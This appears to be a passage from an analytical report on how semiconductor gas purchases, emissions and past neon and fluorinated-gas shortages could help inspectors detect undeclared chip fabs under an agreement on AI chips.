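Tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) leaves metal on the wafer. The wafer sits on a hot plate, usually at 300 to 400°C, and the reaction takes place in two stages:

1. A little silane starts the layer: 2WF₆ + 3SiH₄ → 2W + 3SiF₄ + 6H₂.
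2. Hydrogen then builds it up: WF₆ + 3H₂ → W + 6HF.

The gas can reach into narrow holes and fill them evenly with tungsten. In logic chips, tungsten mostly fills the short contacts between transistors and the copper wiring above. In 3D NAND, it also forms the word lines, the horizontal conductors that select a row of memory cells. The newest chips stack more than 300 layers of word lines.

A logic fab needs little tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆). If each wafer receives half a micrometre of tungsten in total and half the gas reacts, the fab uses about 2.2 grams of WF₆ per wafer, or some 260 kilograms a year for the reference fab. *Tungsten Hexafluoride*, an investment newsletter by Global Semi Research (2026), puts world demand in 2025 at 9,000 to 10,000 tonnes. If the world's chipmakers processed about 8 million square metres of silicon, they used an average of about 84 grams per 300-millimetre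 wafer, nearly 40 times the logic estimate. The half-micrometre figure is only a guess, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that memory production accounts for most of the demand.

Germane (GeH₄) supplies the germanium, and silane the silicon, for silicon-germanium layers. A layer of this material beside a transistor's channel squeezes the silicon in the channel and lets current flow faster. Logic makers introduced these layers with the 90-nanometre generation, so germane use does not indicate an advanced fab.

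Dopant gases, such as arsine, phosphine and boron trifluoride, are used in tiny amounts to make every kind of chip. Even a heavy total dose of 10¹⁶ boron atoms per square centimetre is the boron from less than a milligram of boron trifluoride per wafer. If one molecule in 20 delivered its boron to the wafer, the reference fab would need about 2 kilograms a year.

### The emissions equation

Governments estimate fab emissions from gas purchases, because few fabs measure their exhaust continuously. The common reference is the 2019 refinement of the inventory guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For each gas and type of process, the calculation is:

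emission = C × (1 − U) × (1 − a × d)

- C is the mass of gas fed into the process.
- U is the fraction that the process breaks down. It includes fluorine that does no useful work.
- a is the share of the gas that passes through working abatement equipment.
- d is the destruction efficiency, the fraction of the gas reaching that equipment that it destroys.

Plasma fragments can also recombine into new gases. The emission of each by-product is C × B × (1 − a × d), where B is the mass of by-product formed per kilogram of gas fed in and d is the efficiency for that by-product.

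Japan's Ministry of the Environment uses the IPCC method with data on purchases, reaction rates and abatement. The American rule, in eCFR's *Calculating GHG emissions*, has the same structure and adds a factor for the time the abatement equipment is out of service. Under this rule, a fab calculates its gas consumption (C) by adding its purchases to its opening stock, then subtracting its closing stock and any gas it sends back, including what is left in returned cylinders (the heel). Declared fabs in countries with such rules therefore already keep the records an inspector would need.

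According to the consortium, the IPCC's default efficiencies are 89% for CF₄ and 95% to 99% for the other fluorocarbons. The table below uses the 2024 American defaults from eCFR's *Table I-4 to Subpart I of Part 98* and CustomsMobile's *Table I-16 to Subpart I of Part 98*. These are close to the IPCC's defaults where the two sets overlap. For example, in both sets, each kilogram of C₄F₆ fed in produces 0.059 kilograms of CF₄ and 0.062 kilograms of C₂F₆.

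| Gas and use (300 mm wafers) | Share not broken down (1 − U) | CF₄ formed per kg fed in (B) | Destruction efficiency (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF₄, etching | 65% | – | 87% |
| C₄F₈, etching | 18% | 0.045 kg | 93% |
| C₄F₆, etching | 15% | 0.059 kg | 95% |
| SF₆, etching | 30% | 0.033 kg | 95% |
| NF₃, etching | 16% | 0.044 kg | 96% |
| NF₃, remote plasma cleaning | 1.8% | 0.037 kg | 96% |
| NF₃, in-situ plasma cleaning | 20% | 0.037 kg | 96% |
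| NF₃, cleaning with heat alone | 28% | 0.010 kg | 96% |

Before abatement, a kilogram of CF₄ used for etching releases 36 times as much unreacted gas as a kilogram of NF₃ used for remote cleaning. CF₄ is also the hardest of these gases to destroy.

### How much NF₃ the reference fab uses

Chipmakers rarely publish gas use per wafer, and model estimates differ widely. Use can also be estimated from the default emission factors that American regulators use to decide whether a fab is large enough to report. CustomsMobile's *Table I-1 to Subpart I of Part 98* gives a default of 0.04 kilograms of NF₃ emitted per square metre of silicon. Because 1.8% of NF₃ survives remote cleaning, this implies use of 2.2 kilograms per square metre, or about 19 tonnes a year for the reference fab. With in-situ cleaning, the same emissions would imply less than 2 tonnes a year. The default is probably too low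 for a modern fab, because the same table lists one kilogram per square metre for C₂F₆, the gas that NF₃ replaced.

Flow rates give an independent estimate of NF₃ use. If a wafer goes through 15 depositions, each followed by one minute of cleaning at 5 litres a minute, it takes 75 litres of NF₃, or about 240 grams. That adds up to 29 tonnes a year.

An academic model gives a far higher figure. Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues (2025), in *ForgetMeNot*, estimate the fluorinated emissions from making a given chip. For a 14-nanometre processor from an Intel fab in Oregon, they use 0.003 grams of cleaning gas per square millimetre per step, with 15 cleaning steps. Over a whole 300-millimetre wafer:

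- 0.003 × 15 × 70,700 mm² ≈ 3,200 grams per wafer
- 120,000 wafers × 3.2 kg ≈ 380 tonnes a year

This is implausible. Cleaning after every wafer would take 67 litres of NF₃ each time, or 13 minutes of flow at 5 litres a minute. With remote cleaning, the fab would release about 0.8 kilograms per square metre before abatement, 20 times the American default.

Basu Roy and colleagues multiply the model's coefficient by the area of one chip, rather than the whole wafer, and treat the result as the use per wafer. They also assume wafers 150 millimetres across, although fabs make such processors on 300-millimetre wafers. Scaled up to that size, their method gives about 100 grams per wafer, one-thirtieth of the first reading. Their formula counts as emissions the 10% of the gas that a fab fails to capture, but their published emissions for etching and cleaning match a calculation that counts the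 captured 90% instead. They report results within 5% of real fab emissions, but that can't confirm the coefficient, because errors in gas use and in recovery can cancel out.

Without the 380-tonne figure and the in-situ case, the estimates range from 12 to 29 tonnes a year. A reasonable working figure is 25 tonnes, or about 200 grams per wafer, though the true amount could be half or twice that. Multi-patterning would push the amount towards the upper end.

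That is roughly 50 to 90 times the mass of neon the fab puts through its lasers. A four-year stockpile would be 100 tonnes of toxic, oxidising gas in pressurised containers, much harder to hide than a lorryload of neon.

### Emissions with and without abatement

Abatement units burn the exhaust, heat it or pass it through a second plasma, and most then wash it with water. Vacuum pumps dilute the exhaust with nitrogen, so the unit has to heat a lot of nitrogen to destroy a little NF₃. According to the consortium, this dilution is why fabs cannot demonstrate the 99.99% destruction that other industries achieve with concentrated streams. Older fabs may also lack the space, fuel lines or water treatment needed to add abatement units.

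For the reference fab, suppose that typical abatement treats 80% of the gas at the American default efficiencies. Very good abatement treats 99% and destroys 99% of the NF₃ and 95% of the CF₄. With 25 tonnes of NF₃ used in remote cleaning:

- no abatement: 25,000 kg × 0.018 = 450 kg of NF₃
- typical: 450 kg × (1 − 0.80 × 0.96) ≈ 104 kg
- very good: 450 kg × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 9 kg

The cleaning also produces CF₄ when the films on the chamber walls contain carbon, as many modern insulators do. At the default rate, the fab emits up to 925 kilograms of CF₄ a year without abatement, 281 with typical abatement and 55 with very good abatement. In each case it releases more CF₄ than NF₃, the cleaning gas itself.

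Abatement systems that burn fuel can add to a fab's CF₄ emissions. About half the mass of the NF₃ leaves the chamber as fluorine gas (F₂), which can react with the fuel. Semiconductor Digest reports that the IPCC added this source to its 2019 refinement. The American rule sets a default of 0.116 kilograms of CF₄ for each kilogram of fluorine entering such a burner, unless tests show otherwise. If the reference fab sent 80% of its exhaust through these burners, they would produce 12,500 kilograms of fluorine × 0.80 × 0.116 = 1,160 kilograms of CF₄. The fab would then emit less NF₃ than without abatement but more CF₄. Its operators could avoid the extra CF₄ by choosing electrically heated or plasma units.

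Good abatement makes a fab harder to find from its exhaust but leaves more evidence in its waste, because the fluorine remains after the gas is destroyed. The 25 tonnes of NF₃ contain 20 tonnes of fluorine. Washing the exhaust turns most of the captured fluorine into hydrofluoric acid, and adding lime to the waste water turns the acid into solid calcium fluoride. If the fab captured nearly all the fluorine, it would have to dispose of about 40 tonnes of calcium fluoride a year.

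### Why emissions are a poor guide to production

An analyst who knew a site's NF₃ emissions would have to solve the equation for gas use. A site that emits 100 kilograms a year uses half a tonne if it cleans in situ without abatement, but about 280 tonnes if it has remote cleaning and very good abatement. The same emissions could therefore come from a small laboratory line or from a plant ten times the size of the reference fab.

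Default efficiencies may also be too high. Shi, Wang and Xia measured destruction efficiencies for the main process gases and used them to estimate the 2022 emissions of Shanghai's chip industry. Their estimates were 7.4 to 23 times as high as those based on the IPCC's 2019 defaults. For a gas with a default of 97%, emissions 7.4 times as high would mean that the equipment destroys only 78% of the gas that reaches it, and 23 times as high would mean 31%. Efficiencies may be higher elsewhere, but an inspector should not rely on the defaults in a country whose fabs have never tested their equipment.

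The emissions that chipmakers report change with abatement and accounting as well as with output. Interface's *Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again* (2026) adds up the direct emissions of 29 chipmakers. Process chemicals, mostly fluorinated gases, account for 80% to 90% of these emissions. The total fell by 30% between 2021 and 2023, from 27.3 to 19.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and rose by 7% in 2024. Interface attributes short-term reductions mostly to abatement equipment. Part of the rise may be due to a change in accounting, because Samsung included NF₃ in its direct emissions for the first time in 2024.

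Interface suggests that demand for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used beside AI processors, also contributed to the rise. Emissions from SK hynix, the largest producer, grew from 2.3 to 3.7 million tonnes. The explanation is plausible, but this memory made up only about 5% of the market for DRAM, a computer's working memory, in 2024. It is also made by stacking finished chips, which does not add layers to each wafer as stacking does in 3D NAND. The additional gas is used to etch vertical connections through the chips and to process more wafers, since Micron says that each bit of this memory displaces three bits of ordinary DRAM.

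### Other industries that use the gases

Display makers also clean their deposition chambers with NF₃, on a much larger scale. The regulators' default emission rate is 1.29 grams per square metre of glass, compared with 40 grams per square metre of silicon. But a large display factory can process 10 million square metres of glass a year, which would release about 13 tonnes of NF₃. By the same defaults, the reference fab would release 340 kilograms. If the fab were next to such a factory, its emissions could make no noticeable difference to the NF₃ in the air downwind.

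Solar cell makers also use NF₃, along with silane. The US default for abatement is 60% in display and solar factories, compared with 96% for NF₃ in chip fabs. A kilogram of NF₃ bought by a display or solar factory may therefore result in more NF₃ emissions than a kilogram bought by a chip fab.

Aluminium smelters emit CF₄ when the molten salt in their cells runs short of alumina. They do not buy the gas, so they complicate air measurements but not purchase records. SF₆ is common in both air measurements and purchase records because power companies fill high-voltage switches with it, a use described in the IPCC's *IPPU Sector Users' Guidebook* (2025). CH₂F₂ is also the refrigerant R-32, found in millions of air conditioners.

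| Gas | Main use in a fab | Other users or sources | Possible substitutes | What large use suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF₄ | Etching | Displays, solar cells; emitted by aluminium smelters | Other fluorocarbons for some steps | Any chip |
| CHF₃, CH₂F₂, CH₃F | Etching insulators | Refrigeration, mainly CH₂F₂ | One another, for some steps | Any chip |
| C₄F₈ | Etching deep holes | Sensors with moving parts | C₄F₆, C₅F₈ | Any chip, especially memory |
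| C₄F₆ | Etching narrow, deep holes | Few | C₄F₈, C₅F₈ | 3D memory or advanced logic |
| SF₆ | Etching silicon | Switchgear, displays, sensors | NF₃ for some steps | Any chip |
| NF₃ | Chamber cleaning | Displays, solar cells | On-site fluorine, COF₂ | Any chip |
| WF₆ | Depositing tungsten | Few | Molybdenum compounds | 3D memory |
| Silane | Depositing silicon films | Displays, solar cells | Disilane, dichlorosilane | Any chip |
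| Germane | Depositing silicon-germanium | Some solar cells | Digermane | Logic or radio chips |
| Arsine, phosphine, BF₃ | Doping | LEDs, solar cells | Solid sources | Any chip |

Combinations of gases can be more informative than single gases. Manufacturers make the vertical connections in stacked memory with the Bosch process, which alternates bursts of SF₆ to etch silicon with C₄F₈ to coat the walls. A site that bought large amounts of both might be making memory for AI processors, but it might equally be making motion sensors and other chips with moving parts, which rely on the same process. The regulators' default for SF₆ is 1.86 kilograms per square metre for chips with moving parts, nine times the figure for ordinary semiconductors.

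### On-site fluorine

An operator could stop buying NF₃ by feeding the chambers fluorine gas made in a small plant beside the fab, which splits hydrogen fluoride with an electric current. The consortium cites recent research on this method. Fluorine does not warm the climate and is too reactive to last long in the air. But it is highly toxic and corrosive, so pipes that carry it at higher concentrations must be made of nickel or nickel alloys.

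To replace the fluorine in 25 tonnes of NF₃, the reference fab would need about 21 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride a year, which would hardly stand out in such a large market. Existing fabs have good reason not to switch because they would have to requalify every cleaning process, but the designers of a new undeclared fab could plan to use fluorine made on site from the start. An inspector would then find no NF₃ purchases or emissions, although CF₄ could still form if the fluorine reacted with carbon-containing films or burner fuel.

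Carbonyl fluoride (COF₂) is another option. TechInsights' *Greener Options for Plasma Cleaning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that researchers at the memory maker Micron have explored it as a cleaning gas with less effect on the climate. It would be less convenient for a fab trying to hide its activity, because the fab would probably have to buy it from one of a few specialised suppliers.

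### Are WF₆ and C₄F₆ more specific than NF₃?

C₄F₆ and WF₆ distinguish chip fabs from other factories better than NF₃ does. The American table of emission factors for chip fabs lists C₄F₆, but the table for display factories, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Table I–6 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2024), covers NF₃, SF₆, CF₄ and several other gases but not C₄F₆. Regulators would probably have included it if display makers used it in quantity. WF₆ has few buyers outside the chip industry because metalworkers can coat parts with tungsten by cheaper methods.

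The difference matters when false alarms are the main problem. In the earlier example, an indicator that wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 legitimate sites produced 50 false alarms. Suppose 600 of those sites make displays, solar cells or light-emitting diodes. If they never buy WF₆, only 400 sites could be wrongly flagged, and the same 5% rate would produce 20 false alarms. The remaining buyers would nearly all be chip fabs, which an agreement would require states to declare. Inspectors could then compare deliveries with the list of declared sites. A regular shipment of WF₆ to an unlisted address would need explaining, whereas NF₃ might be going to a display factory.

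Neither WF₆ nor C₄F₆ is good evidence of advanced chips. Jackson told ChinaTalk that every chip needs the industry's basic set of gases. Chipmakers were already using tungsten contacts in the 1990s, although Global Semi Research emphasises WF₆'s role in memory and in logic below 12 nanometres. C₄F₆ is a somewhat better sign of fine features, but the largest buyers of both gases are likely to be makers of 3D NAND, a type of storage chip that is of little concern in an agreement on AI processors.

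C₄F₆ and WF₆ are also easier to replace than they appear. C₄F₈ and C₅F₈ can replace C₄F₆ in some processes, though they give less control over the shape of the hole. Global Semi Research names molybdenum as a long-term alternative to tungsten, and the WF₆ shortage that began in 2026 has given chipmakers a commercial reason to switch.

Diversion is the more serious weakness. A state could order extra gas for a declared fab and move it to an undeclared one. At the world average of 84 grams per wafer, a declared memory fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month uses about 100 tonnes of WF₆ a year. Ordering another 260 kilograms to supply the reference fab would add only 0.3%, well within ordinary variation. NF₃ would be harder to divert. A declared fab ten times the size of the reference fab would use about 250 tonnes a year, so ordering another 25 tonnes for the reference fab would raise its purchases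 by 10%, which inspectors might notice if they knew how many wafers it had processed. WF₆ is the better gas for identifying an unexpected buyer, and NF₃ for checking whether a known buyer uses all that it orders.

A few dopant gases are even more specific indicators. SEMI lists boron trifluoride made with boron-11 and germanium tetrafluoride made with germanium-72. Suppliers enrich these gases in a single isotope because an ion implanter selects atoms by mass and wastes the others. Hardly anyone without an implanter would want them. But a fab uses around 2 kilograms of boron trifluoride a year, so it could store enough for a decade in a few cylinders. It could also use the ordinary gas and accept a weaker beam.

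## The neon shortages of 2014–2015 and 2022

Events in Ukraine have twice cut off a large share of the world's neon. The two shortages are natural experiments, because supply fell for reasons that had little to do with how many chips fabs were making. Chip production still grew in both 2015 and 2022, mainly because fabs had stocks, found other suppliers and ran their lasers on less neon. This suggests that fabs don't have to buy neon in step with their output.

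### From steelworks to laser gas

Steelmakers blow oxygen through molten iron, so large steelworks have their own air separation units. The neon comes off with the nitrogen and helium in a crude mixture that is only about half neon. A separate plant purifies it to more than 99.999% for use in lasers. The Joint Research Centre's *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's science service, puts the smallest unit worth equipping for rare gases at 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a day. Such a unit takes in about 3.5 million cubic metres of air a day, containing only 64 cubic metres of neon.

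The Soviet Union equipped all the oxygen plants at its steelworks to recover neon, krypton and xenon. Fukuda links the large neon capacity to Soviet research on laser weapons. The successor states had far more neon than they could sell, and from 1990 to 2012 many plants released the crude gas into the air.

Iceblick, a company in Odesa, long dominated the Ukrainian neon trade. After it broke up, Ingas and Cryoin took over much of its market, according to *Edelgase* (Elsner, 2018), a study for the German Mineral Resources Agency. Cryoin's plant was in Odesa. Ingas worked in Mariupol, where the Azovstal and Ilyich steelworks produced crude gas, and it also bought crude neon from Russian steelworks. Neon that fabs bought as Ukrainian could therefore have come from Russia.

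### The shortage of 2014–2015

Supply was shrinking before the fighting began. Four large air separation units in Eastern Europe closed between 2012 and 2015, and Elsner estimates that world capacity for crude neon fell by 125 million litres a year despite new plants in China. In mid-2014, unrest closed another unit, in Ukraine, that had supplied 8% of the world's crude neon.

Elsner reports that by 2015 production had fallen to 415 million litres while demand had risen to 477 million. Fukuda's figures, given earlier, are almost the same. But part of the demand came from buyers stockpiling neon, so the gap overstates the shortage of neon for lasers.

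Other reports suggest a larger loss. Silicon Semiconductor reported that Iceblick supplied over 70% of the world's neon and that its output fell by 60% in 2015, which would have removed 42% of world supply. Export records suggest a smaller loss. *A PE Model of Neon Exports from Ukraine* (DeCarlo, Goodman and Riker, 2022), a working paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission, reports that Ukraine's exports of rare gases fell by 35%, from about 251,000 to 162,000 cubic metres. At a 70% market share, that fall would have removed about a quarter of world supply.

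Estimates of the price rise run from threefold to a hundredfold, mostly because they refer to different stages of the trade. Ukraine's average export price rose from $51 to $174 per cubic metre between 2014 and 2015. Fukuda's sixfold rise is for the bottles that chipmakers bought, and works out at an increase from $167 to $1,000 per cubic metre. *Another volatile year for rare gases* (2016), in the trade magazine gasworld, mentions increases of up to 100-fold, which probably applied only to small, urgent purchases.

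Fabs kept working through the 2014–2015 shortage. Shipments of silicon wafers to chipmakers, the nearest public measure of world fab activity, rose by about 3% in 2015.

The shortage then quickly became a glut. New plants, mostly in China, added about 20% to supply in early 2016, and gasworld estimates that the laser makers' gas-saving software cut demand by about 20%. Ukraine's average export price fell to $98 in 2016 and $67 in 2017. By then, according to gasworld's *The ever changing rare gas market*, plants in Russia and Ukraine were again venting crude neon because they had no customers for it.

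Low prices discouraged anyone from building backup production outside Ukraine. Linde put $250 million into a Texas plant designed to make 40 million litres a year, according to SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war*. But DeCarlo and Goodman (2022), in *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, could not find out what happened to the investment.

### How much neon stopped in 2022

The market was already tight when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2021, China closed two large steel mills that also produced rare gases, partly to reduce pollution before the Winter Olympics. gasworld estimates that this removed about 10% of the world's rare gas supply.

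Cryoin stopped work on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, to protect its employees. Ingas stopped as Russian forces besieged Mariupol. Reuters disclosed both closures in a report carried by TechCentral on 11 March, and calculated that the two companies had supplied 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon. It based the calculation on the companies' production figures and an estimate by the market research firm Techcet that chipmakers had used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021.

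The calculation is easy to repeat. A cubic metre of neon weighs about 0.85 kilograms at 15°C. Ingas sold about 75% of its output to the chip industry, and Cryoin is assumed here to have sold all of it there:

- Ingas: 15,000–20,000 m³ a month × 75% = 11,250–15,000 m³
- Cryoin: 10,000–15,000 m³ a month
- together: 21,250–30,000 m³ a month, or 255,000–360,000 m³ a year
- at 0.85 kg per m³: about 217–306 tonnes
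- share of 540 tonnes: 40–57%

Reuters' range falls well within this one, but Ukraine's customs records support it less well. The country exported about 203,000 cubic metres of rare gases in 2021, or 173 tonnes if it was all neon, which would be at most 32% of Techcet's total. Counting all of Ingas's output, the two companies claimed to make 300,000 to 420,000 cubic metres a year, up to twice Ukraine's recorded exports. They may have quoted what their plants could produce in a good month. The closures therefore removed between a third and a little over half of the neon that chipmakers used.

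Techcet's total is uncertain as well. It equals about 635 million litres for chips alone, whereas Elsner reports about 360 million litres of purified neon for all uses in 2017. Chipmaking did not grow nearly enough in four years to explain the difference, and Elsner warns that outsiders cannot verify the few published figures for this market.

Korean data support Techcet's world figure over Elsner's. In early 2022, the steelmaker POSCO opened a plant that can produce 22,000 cubic metres of neon a year, or 16% of Korean demand according to the Joint Research Centre. Korean demand would then be about 137,500 cubic metres, which is 22% of Techcet's world figure but 38% of Elsner's. South Korea has between a fifth and a quarter of the world's wafer capacity, so 22% is much more plausible. Techcet's figure also implies about 70 litres of neon per square metre of silicon, or 590,000 litres a year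 for the reference fab, which is near the top of the range estimated earlier.

### Why the published shares differ

Many articles give Ukraine a larger share than Reuters did. Most of the disagreement arises because the percentages describe different years or products.

| Share | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ukraine's share of all crude rare gases, 2022 | Joint Research Centre |
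| 45–54% | Ingas and Cryoin's share of chip-grade neon | TechCentral |
| About 50% | Ukraine's share of world neon, 2022 | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| 50–70% | Ukraine's share of world neon before the invasion | SPIE |
| About 70% | Ukraine's share of neon sold to chipmakers, 2014 | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| Up to 90% | Ukraine's share of American neon imports in the decade to 2022 | DeCarlo and Goodman |

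Ukraine lost about 20 percentage points of the world market after 2014, so the 50% to 70% range probably combines older and newer estimates. The 10% figure is so low because it also covers krypton and xenon, and because it counts crude gas under the country whose steelworks produced it. The 90% figure describes the dependence of one group of buyers. ASML reportedly bought only 20% of its neon from Russia and Ukraine.

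### Prices and purchases, month by month

South Korea is the best place to follow the shortage because it publishes separate import figures for neon, which most countries combine with other rare gases. In 2021 it bought 60% of its imported neon from China, 23% from Ukraine and 5.2% from Russia, according to ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper. The table combines ETNews's figures with those of Son (2022) and of *Semiconductor “cold wave” and the impact of localization in South Korea*, a Korean report that a gas vendor reposted in March 2023. All three sources use data from the Korea Customs Service.

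| Month | Import price per tonne | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $122,000 | POSCO and the gas company TEMC ship their first neon |
| April 2022 | $1.46 million | SK hynix starts using it |
| May 2022 | $2.48 million | Imports from China reach a record 17.1 tonnes |
| June 2022 | $2.9 million | Russia restricts exports of rare gases |
| Early 2023 | $53,700 | Imports from all countries fall to 2.4 tonnes a month |

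The April and May prices are for Chinese neon only, but by then Korea was buying little from anyone else. Prices inside China had started rising earlier. The price of 99.9% neon, which is not pure enough for lasers, quadrupled between October 2021 and late February 2022, to more than 1,600 yuan (about $250) per cubic metre. The Joint Research Centre cites a tenfold rise in March.

At the June peak, a 6,000-litre bottle cost Korean importers about $15,000, compared with the $6,000 that Fukuda reported for late 2015. A gas company official told ETNews that chipmakers were still paying first-quarter prices after import prices had risen more than sixfold. The price chipmakers paid peaked at 30 million won (about $23,000) for a 47-litre cylinder, which holds roughly 6,000 litres of compressed neon, according to TheElec. During 2023 the price fell to 5 million won (about $3,800), and the industry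 expected it to return to its pre-war level.

Import prices had already collapsed. The early 2023 price of $53,700 is about $46 per cubic metre, less than Ukraine charged in 2014. All of Korea's neon imports that month came from Russia, even though Russia had extended its export restrictions. In about a year, Korea's main supplier had changed from China to Russia, and Ukraine had dropped out.

Later prices are harder to follow because suppliers sell mostly on confidential long-term contracts. Agarwal (2026), in *Neon Gas Price Trend Analysis 2026*, describes the market as firm in the second quarter of 2026 and attributes this to demand from chipmakers, with world chip sales up 93.9% on a year earlier. But higher chip prices can raise sales even if factories process no more wafers, so neon use probably grew much less than sales did.

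### Why the price rose so far

DeCarlo and colleagues tried in July 2022 to predict the effect of the war on neon prices. Their model assumes that chipmakers need a fixed quantity Q, of which Ukraine supplies X and other countries supply the rest:

Q = X + α × P^ε

- P is the price.
- α sets the scale of supply from outside Ukraine.
- ε is the elasticity of that supply, or how strongly it responds to the price.

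The elasticity calculated from exports and prices in 2014 and 2015 is 0.49, so a 10% price rise increases the neon supply by about 5%. The price would rise by 84% if Ukraine's exports fell by 35%, and by 195% if they fell by 70%. If exports fell to zero, the same equation gives a price about four times the old one (2^(1/0.49) ≈ 4.1).

The actual increase in Korea was far larger. Son reports an average import price of $1.9 million a tonne for January to August 2022, more than 32 times the 2021 average. Korea had been paying unusually little before the war, but the increase was still about sevenfold when measured against Ukraine's average 2021 export price of $228 per cubic metre.

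The elasticity may have been too high from the start. DeCarlo and colleagues assumed that world demand was the same in 2015 as in 2014. This would require supply from outside Ukraine to have grown by 83% in one year, but Elsner found the market well short of neon that year. A lower elasticity would have produced a higher forecast for 2022.

Fixed demand also poorly describes what buyers did. TheElec reports that customers bought in bulk to build up their inventories. They were competing for neon they did not yet need, which pushed up the price without any increase in chip production. Fixed demand is a reasonable assumption for the neon that lasers use, because no fab would stop work to save on gas. Even at $23,000 a bottle, the reference fab would spend only $10 to $20 on neon per wafer, and a finished wafer is worth thousands of dollars.

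### What kept the fabs running

Reports from early 2022 put chipmakers' neon stocks at anywhere from one to twelve months' use, according to the Joint Research Centre. Korean companies usually held more than three months' worth. This is far more than the small safety stocks that Jackson described for fab materials in general, probably because neon is easy to store.

A fab's neon stock lasts longer when only part of its supply stops. A fab that holds S months of neon and loses a fraction f of its deliveries can keep running for S / f months. With three months of neon in stock and half its deliveries gone, it can run for six months. If it also cuts its neon use by a quarter, it draws down the stock half as fast and can run for a year.

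Korean fabs were less exposed than most because only 28% of their neon imports had come from Ukraine and Russia. A three-month stock could have covered that loss for almost eleven months. At an American fab that relied on Ukraine for 90% of its neon, the same stock would have covered the loss for little more than three months. Yet Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* and co-hosted the ChinaTalk interview, said the crisis hardly affected chip production. American fabs must therefore have held larger stocks, reduced their use or found other neon fairly soon.

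Before switching suppliers, a fab normally has to qualify the new source of laser gas by testing its purity and its effect on the laser, which DeCarlo and Goodman estimate takes 3 to 18 months. During the 2015 shortage, Gigaphoton launched a programme to shorten qualification from between six and twelve months to as little as one. Korean chipmakers already bought most of their neon in China, so they could order more from suppliers they had approved.

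New production was slower to arrive, with estimates of the time needed to add neon capacity ranging from nine months to three years. POSCO's plant was ready in time only because the company had begun the project with TEMC at the end of 2019, as Asia Economy's *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology for Semiconductor Rare Gas* reports. POSCO recovers crude neon from the oxygen plant at the Gwangyang steelworks, and TEMC purifies it. By October 2022, 40% of the neon SK hynix used was domestic.

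POSCO's experience shows that a country with large steelworks can obtain chip-grade neon without importing any. An undeclared fab might not even need a steelworks. The reference fab uses 300 to 600 cubic metres of neon a year, which is the amount in 16 to 33 million cubic metres of air. If an air separation unit recovered all the neon, it would have to take in only about 1,900 to 3,800 cubic metres of air an hour, which is small for a plant that supplies a fab with nitrogen. Recovering neon on this scale would make no commercial sense, but a state hiding a fab could accept the expense.

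### Wafer output and the chip slump

Chip production was at a record when neon was scarcest. Wafer shipments in the first quarter of 2022 were 10% higher than a year earlier and above the previous record, set in the third quarter of 2021, according to the Joint Research Centre. They kept rising until the autumn, and the 2022 total was about 4% higher than 2021's. Shipments then fell, and the 2023 total was about 14% lower than 2022's.

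A neon shortage is a poor explanation for that fall. Output fell as neon became cheaper. If a lack of gas had held back production, output should have dropped around June 2022, when neon was most expensive, and then recovered. Memory prices also fell steeply in late 2022, whereas a neon shortage would have made chips scarcer and more expensive. TheElec reports that Samsung and SK hynix were running their fabs at lower rates because demand for chips had dropped, and that this reduced their need for neon. The slump therefore helped to end the neon shortage.

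A small effect could still be invisible in wafer shipments. They count the wafers that fabs receive, and a fab may store some before using them. Demand for chips was so strong in early 2022 that production might have grown a little faster if neon had been plentiful. Smaller chipmakers, which hold less gas, could have lost some output without visibly changing the world total. But a loss of output near a third, the low estimate for the share of neon that was missing, would have been obvious in the shipments.

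### What neon purchases can and cannot measure

Over any period, a fab's purchases follow from three other quantities:

neon bought = neon used in the lasers − neon recycled + increase in stock

The change in stock can easily outweigh the rest for a few months. Korean demand of 137,500 cubic metres a year is about 10 tonnes a month. An analyst who treated imports as a measure of production would have concluded in May 2022 that Korean fabs were running at 170% of their normal rate. In early 2023, with imports of 2.4 tonnes and roughly 1.6 tonnes from POSCO, the same analyst would have concluded that they had fallen to 40%. Korean chipmakers did cut production, but even a cut twice as deep as the 14% fall in world wafer shipments would have left them at 72%. They were probably using up neon they had bought the year before.

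The neon consumed inside a fab may still be a good measure of its exposures. A fab could have used the same amount per exposure throughout 2022 while its purchases rose and fell sevenfold. Customs and price data cannot show whether this happened, because they do not record the gas flowing through a laser. Inspectors at a declared fab could estimate consumption much more accurately by correcting its purchases for changes in stock, as the American emissions rule does for fluorinated gases.

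No such records would be available for an undeclared fab, and a shortage would be a good time to stock it with neon. In May 2022, Korea imported about 7 tonnes more neon from China than its fabs normally used in a month, enough to run the reference fab's lasers for 14 to 27 years without recycling. Every chipmaker was hoarding neon that year, so one more large order would have attracted little attention.

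## Shortages of fluorinated gases, tungsten hexafluoride and helium, 2019–2026

Fabs got through the 2022 neon shortage partly by using stored gas. They hold much smaller stocks of most other gases, so a supply cut should affect production sooner. Between 2019 and 2026, export controls, a fire and a war interrupted supplies of hydrogen fluoride, nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) and helium. No chipmaker is known to have closed a fab as a result, although some prices more than doubled and trade routes changed within months.

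### Japan's hydrogen fluoride controls, 2019

Fabs use hydrogen fluoride mainly dissolved in water, as an acid that strips silicon dioxide from wafers, and in much smaller amounts as a dry gas. On 4 July 2019, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, and each review could take up to 90 days. The Japanese government cited lapses in export control, but the two countries were also in dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour.

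Japan supplied about 42% of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports by value in 2018. Before the controls, Japanese customs recorded exports of about 3,000 tonnes a month. The figure fell to 479 tonnes in July and to zero in August. Samsung and SK hynix kept their fabs running throughout, so an analyst who judged Korean chip production from these exports would have wrongly concluded that it had stopped.

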